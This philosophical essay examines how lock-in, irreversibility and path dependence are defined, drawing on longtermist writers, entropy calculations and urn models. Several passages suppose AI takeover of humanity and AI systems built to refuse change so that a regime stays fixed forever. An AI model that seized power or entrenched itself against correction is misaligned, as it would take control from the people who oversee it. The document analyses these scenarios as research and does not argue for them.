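# Lock-in and irreversibility: judging who can still change a feature of the future, and what makes it hard to change

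## Background: what it means for the future to become fixed

Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time. Economists, philosophers and people who study the long-term future use the word for outcomes as different as a technical standard, a form of government and a civilisation's dominant values. They want to know which features that can be changed today could become fixed, and whether anybody could change them afterwards.

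Whether something can be undone depends on which feature of the future is meant, who is trying to change it, and over what time span. Suppose that a ruling coalition, meaning a set of agents who act together, writes a constitution and declares it permanent. A lone citizen cannot undo it, but the coalition can whenever its members agree to, and a foreign army might do so in a month. Some features may also change while others stay the same, as when judges reinterpret the same words, or when the words are repealed but the coalition stays in office. A constitution that is almost certain to survive for ten years may have hardly any chance of surviving for ten thousand. Ordinary legislation raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that a new law can be irreversible for an individual but not for the government.

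### Feature, irreversibility, path dependence and lock-in

A feature is any property of the world whose persistence is in question, stated precisely enough for an observer to tell whether it still holds. "Voters choose the legislature in contested elections" is precise enough, but "freedom survives" is too loose. The wording can determine whether a feature counts as having lasted, as the United States Constitution shows. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that the founders' liberal values have lasted "in modified but recognisable form". If the feature is instead the original text, with its protections for slavery, it ended in the nineteenth century.

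A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it. The usual example is the extinction of a species, since nobody today can bring back the dodo. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The usual example is the standard keyboard layout, since people might well be using a different one now if early manufacturers and typists had settled on it.

A constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment might be locked in, depending on the definition. A determined legislature could ignore the clause, but it may stand for centuries because each generation of officials benefits from it. Some writers count a feature as locked in only when almost nobody can change it, while others count it as locked in when it very probably will not change.

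An outcome can have one of these properties without the other. A shift in climate may have doomed a species whatever anyone did, in which case its loss is irreversible but did not depend on human choice. The typing standard did depend on human choice, but it is reversible because a typist can learn a new layout in a few weeks.

### Why longtermists care, and the wash-out objection

Much of the interest in lock-in comes from longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe roughly as the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. The argument starts from how many people may live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that recorded history covers some 5,000 years, while the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Their most restricted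 estimate is still 100 trillion future people, or about ten billion per century for a million years. If those lives are on average well worth living, and value is simply the sum of welfare, then cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

A natural reply is that the effects of present actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks so quickly with time that near-term effects dominate. For example, an effect that is worth one unit in its first century and halves each century after that adds up to about two units, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion. If effects fade like this, the vast number of future people makes almost no difference to what anyone should do today.

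Greaves and MacAskill use the idea of a persistent state to explain how an action taken now could have lasting effects. They treat history as a path through the space of all the detailed conditions the world could be in at one moment. A persistent state is a region of that space in which the world, once inside, can be expected to remain for an extremely long time. If there are at least two such regions that differ greatly in value, and the world has not yet entered either, then an available action that changes the odds of entering the better one has an effect that does not fade quickly. Human extinction is their prime example. They also describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligent AI to gain world domination and then passes control to an AI successor with the same goals.

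Many people accept the first example but doubt the second. They think extinction is the only exception to washing out, so a longtermist should work to keep humanity alive and leave the quality of the future to later generations. MacAskill makes two objections to this view in his Forethought essay.

He argues first that extinction is less special than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years left to the Earth. Failing that, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If such replacements were as good in expectation as humanity's own future, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. (Greaves and MacAskill had called the chance of *humanity* re-evolving minuscule, which is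 a different claim and compatible with this one.)

MacAskill's other argument concerns AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run is already comparing the quality of two futures. He sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but reject others, such as comparing futures in which different countries become dominant this century.

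He looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that change the expected value of the future. He calls this persistent path dependence. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is a considered judgement rather than a derived result.

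The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects even the exception for extinction. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his arguments rests on our ignorance. If humanity is likely to destroy itself within 10,000 years and ruin the planet in doing so, peaceful human extinction now might leave more good over a billion years, since dolphins and other animals would thrive and a gentler intelligent species might evolve. He uses this scenario to show how easily one can build a story in either direction, not to recommend extinction, and he concedes that an action that obliterated the Earth would be different.

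He also argues that the risk of failure compounds over time. For a present action to make the intended difference in a billion years, a causal chain has to hold the whole way. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it holds is less than one in a number written with a million zeros. Schwitzgebel then assumes, far more optimistically, that humanity survives the next 10,000 years, good values become fixed, and the chance of a break falls to 1% per million years. Even then, the chain has only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

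The main question is how low the rate of breakage can go. MacAskill grants that history so far has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and still leaves the ball in one slot. Schwitzgebel doubts that creative and intelligent descendants would stay bound to present values, and adds that a system rigid enough to bind them might be too rigid to survive surprises. Under his more generous assumptions, a risk of 1% per million years would almost certainly end a billion-year plan but leave a million-year plan with a 99% chance of lasting. An objection that is strong against claims about a billion years can therefore be weak against claims about a million, which is still far longer than any institution has lasted.

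### AGI, singletons and technological maturity

Arguments that the flux could end rely on three ideas. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) assumes AGI in this sense and argues that such systems would make very long-lived institutions feasible, without claiming that anyone will build them. In the permanent constitution example, the coalition would no longer need loyal human judges and police, who age and change their minds.

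A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because followers reward one another. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

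When one state among many stagnates or turns cruel, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform. Bostrom observes that the inhabitants of a bad singleton have none of these protections, because there are no outside states. He thinks that Earth-originating life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

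Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. New inventions have often changed which values prosper. In their Forethought study, Finnveden and colleagues mention farming, which brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread. At technological maturity, major inventions would no longer cause this kind of upheaval, though other causes, such as quarrels among the powerful, could remain.

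### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers on lock-in borrow much of their language from fields that have not settled its meaning either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein complains that the idea of irreversibility is important in medicine, public health and environmental protection but "remains poorly defined". Sunstein (2010) remarks in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. Pols and Romijn warn of the opposite problem, that nothing is irreversible if people could in principle undo the effects of any change given enough time, energy and resources. A definition with either problem cannot distinguish reversible changes from irreversible ones.

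Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. Respective everyday examples are milk that has been stirred into coffee, a severed optic nerve that cannot heal, and the money a company has spent building a railway to a failed mine. For each sense, Manson identifies where the term applies and whether it only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. This distinction matters for lock-in because a person who calls a regime irreversible may be making a prediction, a complaint, or both.

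The best evidence on how researchers use the terms "reversibility" and "irreversibility" comes from environmental science. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 14,705 records of English-language articles with the help of a machine-learning tool, checking about a third by hand. They then screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which the terms played a key role in the argument, the rationale or the results. Of those 91, 74.7% did not define the terms, although more than half used reversibility or irreversibility as a key criterion of the research.

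Buhr and colleagues left out books, near-synonyms such as "irretrievable", and research centred on human well-being or on combined social and ecological systems, so the percentage does not measure how longtermists or political scientists write. They also acknowledge that specialists may have thought they could leave the meaning implicit when writing for each other. But the word is important in these articles, and the articles' findings reach policymakers who do not use it as the specialists do.

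Two senses of "irreversible" stood out in the sample. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on some scale that matters to people. For example, a glacier that would take millennia to regrow is gone for all practical purposes, though not forever. In the categorical sense, no return is possible, as with extinction. Yet even extinction may not be irreversible in this sense. Buhr and colleagues mention so-called de-extinction technologies, whose promoters claim to be able to overcome it, as a sign that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on human motives and inventions. One team used the phrase "permanently irreversible" to distinguish two kinds of change.

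Explicit definitions do not remove the difficulty, as two successive glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change show. In the older one, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took to set in. The newer one compares recovery time with the "time scale of interest" instead. Damage that sets in over 50 years and heals over 300 is irreversible by the older definition. By the newer one, it is irreversible for a planner who looks a century ahead but not for a geologist who thinks in tens of thousands of years.

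### The order of the questions

An assessor of the permanent constitution therefore does best to start by clarifying what the feature is, over what period it is said to be locked in, and whether "locked in" means that nobody can change it or that it probably will not change. The assessor should next ask whether early events decided the outcome or much the same constitution would have emerged anyway. The assessor can then list who could still change it, alone or together, and look for what stands in their way, whether an amendment rule, the dangers of a revolt or the difficulty of agreeing on a replacement.

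Some of the people on that list will be able to repeal the constitution but unwilling to, and the coalition may have built courts, armies or AI systems specifically to refuse. The assessor has to decide how to count them before estimating how long the constitution will last, because an estimate that assumes their loyalty is unreliable if they can waver. Coalition members who are still drafting the text also have to decide whether it should be hard to undo at all.

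## Choosing a definition: nobody can change it, or it probably will not change

A world government might adopt a constitution that it could repeal at any meeting but almost certainly never will. This constitution is reversible under definitions based on what people can do, but locked in under definitions based on what is likely to happen. The choice of definition has practical consequences, since someone who considers the constitution reversible may see little urgency in opposing its adoption.

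### Definitions based on ability

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Existential catastrophes are events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, which means locking it into a bad set of futures. Ord sorts them by which aspects of the future become fixed. There may be no more humans (extinction), no more civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation that continues in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

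The wiki of the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), has a similar definition. Its *Value lock-in* entry defines value lock-in as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life. This is stricter than Ord's phrase, which includes the word "almost".

An ability-based definition is incomplete until somebody specifies whose options count. The world constitution is locked in if only ordinary citizens count, but not if the government's own members do. An assessor also has to put a number on "almost", deciding, for example, whether citizens can change the constitution if a revolt would succeed once in a thousand attempts.

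The difficulty arises within Ord's own classification of unrecoverable dystopias. They can be undesired, where people want to leave but cannot coordinate; enforced, where a small group imposes its will; or desired, where people want the world they have but are misguided. The inhabitants of a desired dystopia might be able to reform it tomorrow if they wanted to. Some desired dystopias are therefore recoverable if "impossible to change" means that people would fail even if they tried. If it means instead that they will never choose to try, calling a dystopia unrecoverable is close to forecasting its inhabitants' choices.

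Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use Ord's definition in their Forethought study because they find it hard to say which entities have which options, especially when those entities were created to dislike certain changes. In an interview with Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism and existential risk, Finnveden said that AI systems with stable preferences are a big part of how he thinks lock-in could happen. He sees little sense in drawing a strong line between such a system disliking a change and being unable to make it.

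### Definitions based on probability

The Forethought study instead defines lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. It applies to features that are at least somewhat important to humanity's long-term future. Such a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, it is notably uncertain what the feature will be like in the long run.
- After that time, it is much less uncertain, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability.

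Human extinction meets both conditions. Finnveden and colleagues also give the example of many independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, after which worldwide coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This can happen without anyone intending it or a ruler enforcing it.

The conditions concern how the feature will eventually turn out, so it can be locked in before it is in place. A country may still have a king when it becomes almost certain to end up as a permanent republic. In the Future Matters interview, Finnveden gives a slightly different definition, which he calls predictable stability: a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Gravity's pull is locked in under that definition, but it never became locked in under the two conditions above, because an informed observer would never have been uncertain about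 it.

Finnveden and colleagues separately define global value lock-in, the case that worries them most. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller subset, and there is hardly any chance that a present or future one will adopt values outside it. Unlike the general definition, this one requires the values to be in place already, but the actors don't have to agree with each other. Two empires with opposed religions could meet the definition if neither will ever convert or be replaced by a power with a third religion. One powerful actor that might still adopt values outside the subset is enough to prevent lock-in.

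Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The Forethought study also applies the term to shorter cases if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. For instance, a set of values might hold for a billion years, until Earth-originating life meets an alien civilisation.

Lock-in may not happen at a single moment, though both definitions refer to one. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use those decades to become stable for a few centuries, and decide along the way which values to fix. MacAskill describes a similar process in his Forethought essay, in which a world government secures its power for 10 years, then for a further 20, then for 40 more. An observer who foresees the whole sequence and judges by what will probably happen might date the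 lock-in to the first decade, but one who judges by whether anyone can still change the outcome might date it much later, since rivals could still remove the government during those early years.

### Whose probability counts

A fall in uncertainty has to be a fall in some forecaster's uncertainty. If the forecaster is an ordinary person, lock-in would happen whenever that person came to believe in it, and a regime that everyone wrongly thought permanent would count as locked in until it fell. Finnveden wants to allow for people being mistaken, but he also calls objective probability "a bit of a fraught concept". One difficulty is that if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, every outcome has an objective probability of 0 or 1. No event could then reduce uncertainty, and every feature of the future would have been settled from the start.

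The Forethought study therefore uses what it calls pseudo-objective probability. This is the forecast of an imaginary observer who is far better informed than anyone alive and has watched the history of millions of civilisations similar to ours. Some processes, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born, are effectively unpredictable, so the observer still treats them as random. If 940,000 out of a million similar civilisations kept a constitution of this kind for a million years, the observer would give it roughly a 94% chance of lasting that long.

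This allows an assessor to be uncertain about whether something is locked in. When Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable, they mean there is a 50% chance that the observer's forecast would be high. Two assessors might both give a regime a 50% chance of surviving for a million years. One is sure that the observer's forecast would also be 50%, so the regime's fate is still open. The other thinks the observer would say either 98% or 2%, with equal chances of each, so the regime's fate is almost settled, though nobody on Earth knows whether it will survive. Ordinary subjective probability is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

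The observer is imaginary, so an assessor can only guess what it would forecast. The guess depends on how similar the other civilisations have to be and on what counts as unpredictable. Suppose that a dictator will abdicate in five years because of a trait that a good enough psychologist could detect today. The abdication is predictable now if the observer knows about the trait, but it remains uncertain until it happens if the observer treats changes of heart as unpredictable. The study does not specify enough about the observer to settle such cases. This matters less when the forecast depends on something robust, such as the absence of any rival power.

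### Narrower definitions

Some definitions apply only to certain kinds of feature or situation. The physicist Jess Riedel, one of Finnveden's co-authors, had earlier based a definition on Bostrom's idea of a singleton. In *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021), values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton and its values do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth. This definition is clear in the scenario Riedel designed it for, but it leaves out any permanent arrangement without a single top agency. The two empires with fixed religions would not count as locked in, even if AGI systems with unchanging goals governed both of them and neither could ever defeat the other.

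In his blog essay *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a situation in which key things about society stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. His examples are who is in power and which religions or ideologies are dominant. He contrasts this with dynamism, where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia.

Karnofsky also describes a future that falls between the two. Societies of digital beings (minds that run on computers) might control everything about their surroundings except the threat of attack by other societies. Competition could then fill most of the galaxy with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings, who may do little except strive for resources. Governments might keep rising and falling, and nobody would have chosen the overall result, but it would be predictable. Karnofsky treats this separately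 from the case where a government fixes whatever properties it likes. This competitive future counts as lock-in on the probability-based definition, and it may also count on an ability-based definition if no society can stop competing without being destroyed.

His remaining possibility is a future of true dynamism, which people might preserve on purpose through measures that enforce diversity and even randomness. Whether such a future is locked in depends on which feature we consider. Who will govern in ten million years is as uncertain as ever, but it has become predictable that no group can permanently settle who governs. So a successful ban on one kind of lock-in is another kind of lock-in, at least by the probability-based definition.

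Researchers who want to measure lock-in may prefer a definition that does not involve forecasts or abilities. Under the simplest such definition, a feature is locked in over a long period if it stays constant between the start and the end, within some margin of error. The margin is needed because hardly anything stays exactly the same. A wall is still the same wall if 0.1% of its stones have moved, for example, but researchers have to choose the margin separately for each subject. Anyone with good records can check whether a feature meets this definition. However, a feature that has met it for centuries may still end soon. In 50 BC the Roman Republic had lasted for more than four and a half centuries, and it ended about two decades later.

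### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, the essay series that contains *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that none of the usual definitions of lock-in is quite right. He first considers defining it as a state that society cannot escape. This definition leaves out cases where powerful agents shape society in a certain way indefinitely, because those agents could change their minds, even though they won't. MacAskill regards these as some of the central cases that people have in mind when they talk about lock-in.

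He then considers defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability. A strict version of this idea in mathematics is the absorbing state, which a randomly changing system never leaves once it has entered. The definition depends on how finely the states are described, and it includes too much if the description is too loose. For example, a society like today's but without its worst flaws, and with plenty of what people now want, might last for thousands of years while its culture, government and beliefs kept changing. Few people would call that society locked in, but it would meet the definition if the state were described only as "a pleasant and prosperous society".

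If the description of states is too fine, the definition leaves out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. Neither boom nor bust is an absorbing state, because each gives way to the other, but together they form a region that the society never leaves. Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states can handle this case, because history can move around inside such a region.

MacAskill thinks the more important problem is that an event can settle the long-run future without preserving anything. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its developers intend. In either case, the system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country became dominant might still affect how good the future is in the long run.

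MacAskill calls the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows, but he thinks it describes a large amount of predictable path dependence. Since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", there is no clear boundary between lock-in and lesser effects. He adds that the term confused readers of his drafts and could make them underestimate how much they can change the course of the future. He therefore prefers "persistent path dependence", and matches its three conditions to the parts of his older framework: contingency (the effect could easily have failed to occur), persistence (it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime) and significance (it predictably changes the future's expected value).

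The second condition is weaker than it may look, because it concerns expected duration. An effect with a 10% chance of lasting as long as civilisation and a 90% chance of vanishing within a century has an expected duration of about a tenth of civilisation's lifetime, which is arguably a meaningful fraction. Yet the effect will very probably disappear, so it would not count as stable in Finnveden's sense. The weaker condition suits MacAskill's purpose, because a 10% chance of influencing a billion years may matter a great deal to someone deciding where to spend money or effort.

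### The definitions applied to the same cases

Five cases show how the definitions differ. The first is the world government that could repeal its constitution but will not. In the second, a sealed machine has tossed a coin to decide which of two constitutions a world government will enforce forever. The coin is still in the air, and nobody can reach it. The third is a world economy that swings between boom and bust every few decades. The fourth is the pyramids of Giza, which have stood for about 4,500 years. The last is a society that has debated its values for a thousand years and is unlikely to change them, but would if it heard a good enough argument.

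| Case | Ability-based | Probability-based | Constant within a margin | AGI singleton with stable values | Persistent path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling government | Reversible, if the government counts | Locked in | Only once it has lasted | Only if an AGI governs | Yes, if a better or worse constitution could easily have won |
| Coin in the air | Locked in | Open until the coin lands | Nothing to measure yet | Not yet | Yes, if one constitution is better |
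| Boom and bust | Depends on whether anyone could end the cycle | The cycle is locked in, but not each year's output | Same as probability-based, once it has lasted | No | Yes, if the cycle was avoidable and does lasting harm |
| Pyramids | Reversible | No, too minor a feature | Locked in | No | No |
| Reflective society | Reversible | Locked in | Only once it has lasted | No | Depends on whether reflection could have led elsewhere |

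The coin is the opposite case to the unwilling government. Nobody can influence it, so a campaigner who wants one of the constitutions has no reason to keep campaigning, but a forecaster still does not know which one will result. An observer who could calculate the result from the coin's spin would consider it settled once the coin was tossed, so Finnveden and colleagues have to say which processes count as random. Many real situations resemble the coin for most of the people they affect. For example, the outcome of a succession struggle inside a closed regime may be uncertain even though the public cannot influence it.

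The pyramids clearly count as locked in if the definition measures how long a feature has already lasted, but they are a poor example under every other definition. A government with enough explosives could flatten them in a week, and they are still standing partly because hardly anyone with the means has wanted to destroy them. They also show why most writers restrict lock-in to features that matter, since otherwise millions of long-lasting boulders would count too.

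The reflective society is a problem for the probability-based definition, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge in the Forethought study. Their definition does not distinguish such a society from someone who rashly fixes their own best guess about how everyone should live, because the future has become predictable in both cases. Most people would object far more strongly to the rash decision.

MacAskill's contingency condition captures part of the difference. If almost any society that reflected carefully would have reached the same values, then those values, unlike one person's hasty guess, did not depend on early accidents. But the condition distinguishes the two cases only if reflection tends to converge. Two thoughtful societies that started from different traditions might reach different values while both remained open to argument, and each society's values would then be as contingent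 as the guess.

Another remedy is to specify what the feature is stable against. The Forethought study points out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. The reflective society's values fit this description. So does the world government's constitution, which is stable against everything except a decision by the government. But the assessor then has to name the agents whose decisions could make a difference, and one attraction of the probability-based definition was that it made this unnecessary.

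### A worked example with four regimes

Suppose four regimes, A, B, C and D, might govern the world in the long run, and the hyper-informed observer gives each a 25% chance. Then A's supporters win a war, and the observer's forecast changes to 94% for A and 2% for each of the others.

Finnveden and colleagues do not specify a measure of uncertainty, but a standard one is entropy. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the probabilities *p*, measured in bits. Before the war, each regime contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. After the war, A contributes 0.94 × 0.089 ≈ 0.084 bits and each of the others contributes 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.113 bits, for a total of about 0.42 bits. Uncertainty has fallen by about 1.58 bits, or 79%, so it is natural to say that the war locked in regime A.

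An ability-based definition may give the opposite verdict. Suppose A has a ruling council that votes every year on whether to keep the regime and could replace it with B by a simple majority. The observer gives A a high probability of lasting because the councillors like it and choose successors who like it too. But the councillors have the votes, authority and means to change the regime, so under an ability-based definition it is reversible. The definitions can also disagree if the war is replaced with a sealed lottery that will pick one of the four regimes at random. Entropy then stays at 2 bits until the draw, even though nobody can influence the result.

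People who agree on the probabilities can still reach different verdicts if they choose different thresholds. If the war had left A at 70% and the others at 10% each, entropy would have fallen by 32%, to about 1.36 bits, which some people would call significant and others would not. The requirement that far fewer outcomes have a "non-trivial" probability is just as sensitive to the choice of threshold. With the original figures of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%, someone who regards anything below 5% as trivial will count one remaining possibility. Someone who draws the line at 1% will count four, as many as before the war, and will conclude that nothing is locked in.

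Entropy also doesn't depend on what the outcomes are worth. If A, B, C and D were four equally good calendars instead of four regimes, the same figures would give the same 79% drop. The calendar case would fail MacAskill's third condition, because which calendar won would make no difference to the value of the future. To apply that condition, an assessor should compare the actual result with the other ways the event could have gone. If the regimes are worth 50, 100, 50 and 0 respectively, the average value is 50 before the war and still 50 after A's victory. But if B had won in the same way, the average would have been 96, so the outcome of the war mattered very much.

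An event can also matter for the long-run future while making that future less predictable. MacAskill observes that a global dictatorship would not necessarily fix the future, because the dictator might later give up power or reflect deeply on what to value. He still thinks it would clearly have persistent, path-dependent effects, since a dictator may well try to hold on to power indefinitely. Suppose the dictator's rise increases the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 40%. Uncertainty about whether there will be permanent tyranny then rises from 0.29 bits to 0.97 bits. By the probability-based definition, nothing has been locked in, even though few events could do more damage to humanity's prospects.

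Conditional forecasts can also distinguish a rash settlement from a considered one. Two societies might each have a 94% chance of keeping regime A, and a 5% chance that somebody will discover a powerful new argument against it. In the rash society, the chance of keeping the regime is 94% whether or not the argument is discovered. In the reflective society, it is 30% if the argument is discovered and 97.4% if it is not, which gives a weighted average of 94%. The overall forecasts are identical, but the conditional forecasts show that only the reflective society is likely to change its regime in response to a good argument.

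### Which definition suits which purpose

An ability-based definition is the right one for anyone deciding whether to try to change something, provided that it specifies the agents and their resources. An opposition party, for example, needs to know what it could achieve, and a forecast that the regime will probably survive may already assume that the party does nothing. The same definition suits questions of responsibility, since people can hardly be blamed for keeping a law they had no power to repeal.

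The probability-based definition is more useful for predicting the long-run future or comparing scenarios, because it covers rulers who could change course but won't. Anyone who uses it should state the period and the threshold, for example "at least a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years". Historians who compare how long past institutions survived can use constancy within a margin of error. Riedel's definition is enough for studying how a single dominant AGI with fixed goals would affect the future. Persistent path dependence is more useful for a longtermist choosing between projects, because it includes value and does not require a sharp cutoff.

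None of these definitions settles whether a lock-in is good or was reached fairly, so an assessor who cares about that has to describe how people made the decision and what could still change their minds. Giving more than one verdict is often best. For example, an assessor might report that the world constitution has a 94% chance of lasting 10,000 years, that the government could repeal it at its next meeting but citizens could not, and that the government would probably ignore a good argument for repeal.

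## Checking whether early events decide the outcome

A forecaster may be confident that the world constitution will last 10,000 years without knowing whether its drafters' choices determined its content. Perhaps a rival delegation nearly won the first vote, and its constitution would have lasted just as long. Or perhaps any world government would have arrived at much the same text within a century or two, because no other arrangement works for long. A campaigner who wants different clauses has good reason to fight hard over the first draft if early votes have lasting effects, but little to gain if every draft leads to the same text.

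An early event that led to the present situation is usually easy to name, but it is much harder to show that a different event would have led to a different outcome and that the difference would have lasted.

### Order, set and state

In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page complains that the term has become "a trendy way to say that history matters". To make it more precise, he distinguishes three ways in which the next outcome of a process can depend on earlier ones:

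- The process is state dependent if all possible histories fall into a fixed, finite number of states, and only the current state affects what happens next. If two parties take turns at the top of the ballot, anyone who knows which party is there now can predict the next ballot.
- It is phat dependent (an anagram of "path") if the next outcome depends on which outcomes have occurred and how often, but not on their order.
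- It is path dependent if the order can matter too.

Suppose jurors announce their opinions one at a time. If each juror considers only how many colleagues have said "guilty" so far, the process is "phat dependent", because the order of the earlier opinions doesn't matter. It is "path dependent" if jurors also give extra weight to whoever spoke first. Most writers use "path dependent" for both, which is fine when the question is only whether early events mattered. The stricter usage helps when someone claims that the timing of an event made the difference.

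Page also asks which part of history affects the outcome. In early path dependence, only events up to a certain date matter. In his example, people draw and replace balls of two colours from an urn until one colour comes up three times in a row, then throw away the balls of the other colour. In recent path dependence, only recent events matter, as when voters judge a government by its last few years.

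The final result of a process can depend on early events even when each step depends only on recent ones. In another of Page's examples, an urn starts with ten numbered balls, five of each colour. After each draw, a new ball of the drawn colour goes in and the oldest ball comes out. The contents soon reflect only the last ten draws, but eventually all ten balls have the same colour, and the other colour can never return. A ruling council of ten could work the same way if its longest-serving member retired each year and the newcomer shared the views of a randomly chosen councillor. A historian who compared each year's council with the previous decade's appointments would find only recent influence, although the earliest appointments may have decided which faction took over for good.

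### Single outcomes and the long run

For lock-in, Page's most important distinction is between outcome dependence and equilibrium dependence. A process is outcome dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. The settlement of the American West may have been only outcome dependent. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where others had moved since 1849, but Page thinks people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike.

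The Ergodic Theorem shows that equilibrium dependence is a hard condition to meet. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a route from any state to any other, however unlikely, then it has only one long-run distribution, whatever its history.

For example, suppose that a world democracy has a 1% chance per century of turning into a dictatorship, and that a dictatorship has a 0.2% chance per century of turning back into a democracy. In the long run, the world is a dictatorship 83% of the time, whichever regime it started with. But the influence of the starting point fades slowly, halving about every 5,700 years. About 89% of it remains after a thousand years and practically none after a million.

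The economic historian Paul David defines path dependence by the absence of this kind of convergence. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), he calls a process path dependent if it cannot shake free of its history. A process with a single inescapable state, he writes, is in a sense "pre-destined". If democracies could turn into dictatorships but never back, every history would end in permanent dictatorship, whatever happened early on.

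If the possible regimes and the chances of moving between them stay fixed, history can permanently affect which regime holds power only if there are at least two regimes (or groups of regimes) that the world can enter but never leave. But the chances may change. If a new technology made it impossible to remove whichever regime held power in 2100, the accidents that put that regime in power would have permanent effects, even if regimes had come and gone for thousands of years before.

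### The Pólya urn

The best-known model of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each time a red ball is drawn, red becomes more likely on the next draw.

The chance of drawing red, red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The chance of drawing blue first and then three reds is also 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Page points out that any two orders with the same counts are equally likely. Three reds and a blue can come in four orders, so the chance of getting three reds in four draws is 4 × 1/20 = 1/5. The chances of getting none, one, two or four reds are also 1/5 each. Every possible number of reds is equally likely, however many draws there are.

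The long-run share of red balls is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. In any single run the share settles down, because one more ball hardly changes the mix in an urn that holds a million, but the value it settles at differs from run to run.

Suppose that eight of the first ten draws are red, so that the urn holds nine red balls and three blue ones. The long-run red share then follows a Beta(9,3) distribution, whose two numbers are the current counts of red and blue balls. Its mean is 9/12 = 0.75, and its variance is (9 × 3)/(12² × 13), or about 0.014. Ten draws have removed about 83% of the original variance, and blue has a 3% chance of ending up with the majority. By the probability-based definition, a red majority is already close to locked in, even though no rule forbids change and any later draw could still be blue.

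Someone adding balls by hand could still give blue the majority with seven. After a million draws with the same proportions, they would need about half a million.

Writers disagree about whether order matters in this urn. The political scientist Paul Pierson says that sequence is crucial because early draws strongly affect where the share settles. Page replies that order makes no difference, since eight red draws and two blue ones leave the same urn in any order. Both are correct. Knowing the order doesn't improve a forecast made by someone who already knows the counts, but someone who could rig a single draw would have much more effect by rigging an early one. Rigging the first draw to be red instead of blue raises the expected long-run red share from 1/3 to 2/3, while rigging the hundredth raises it by only about one percentage point.

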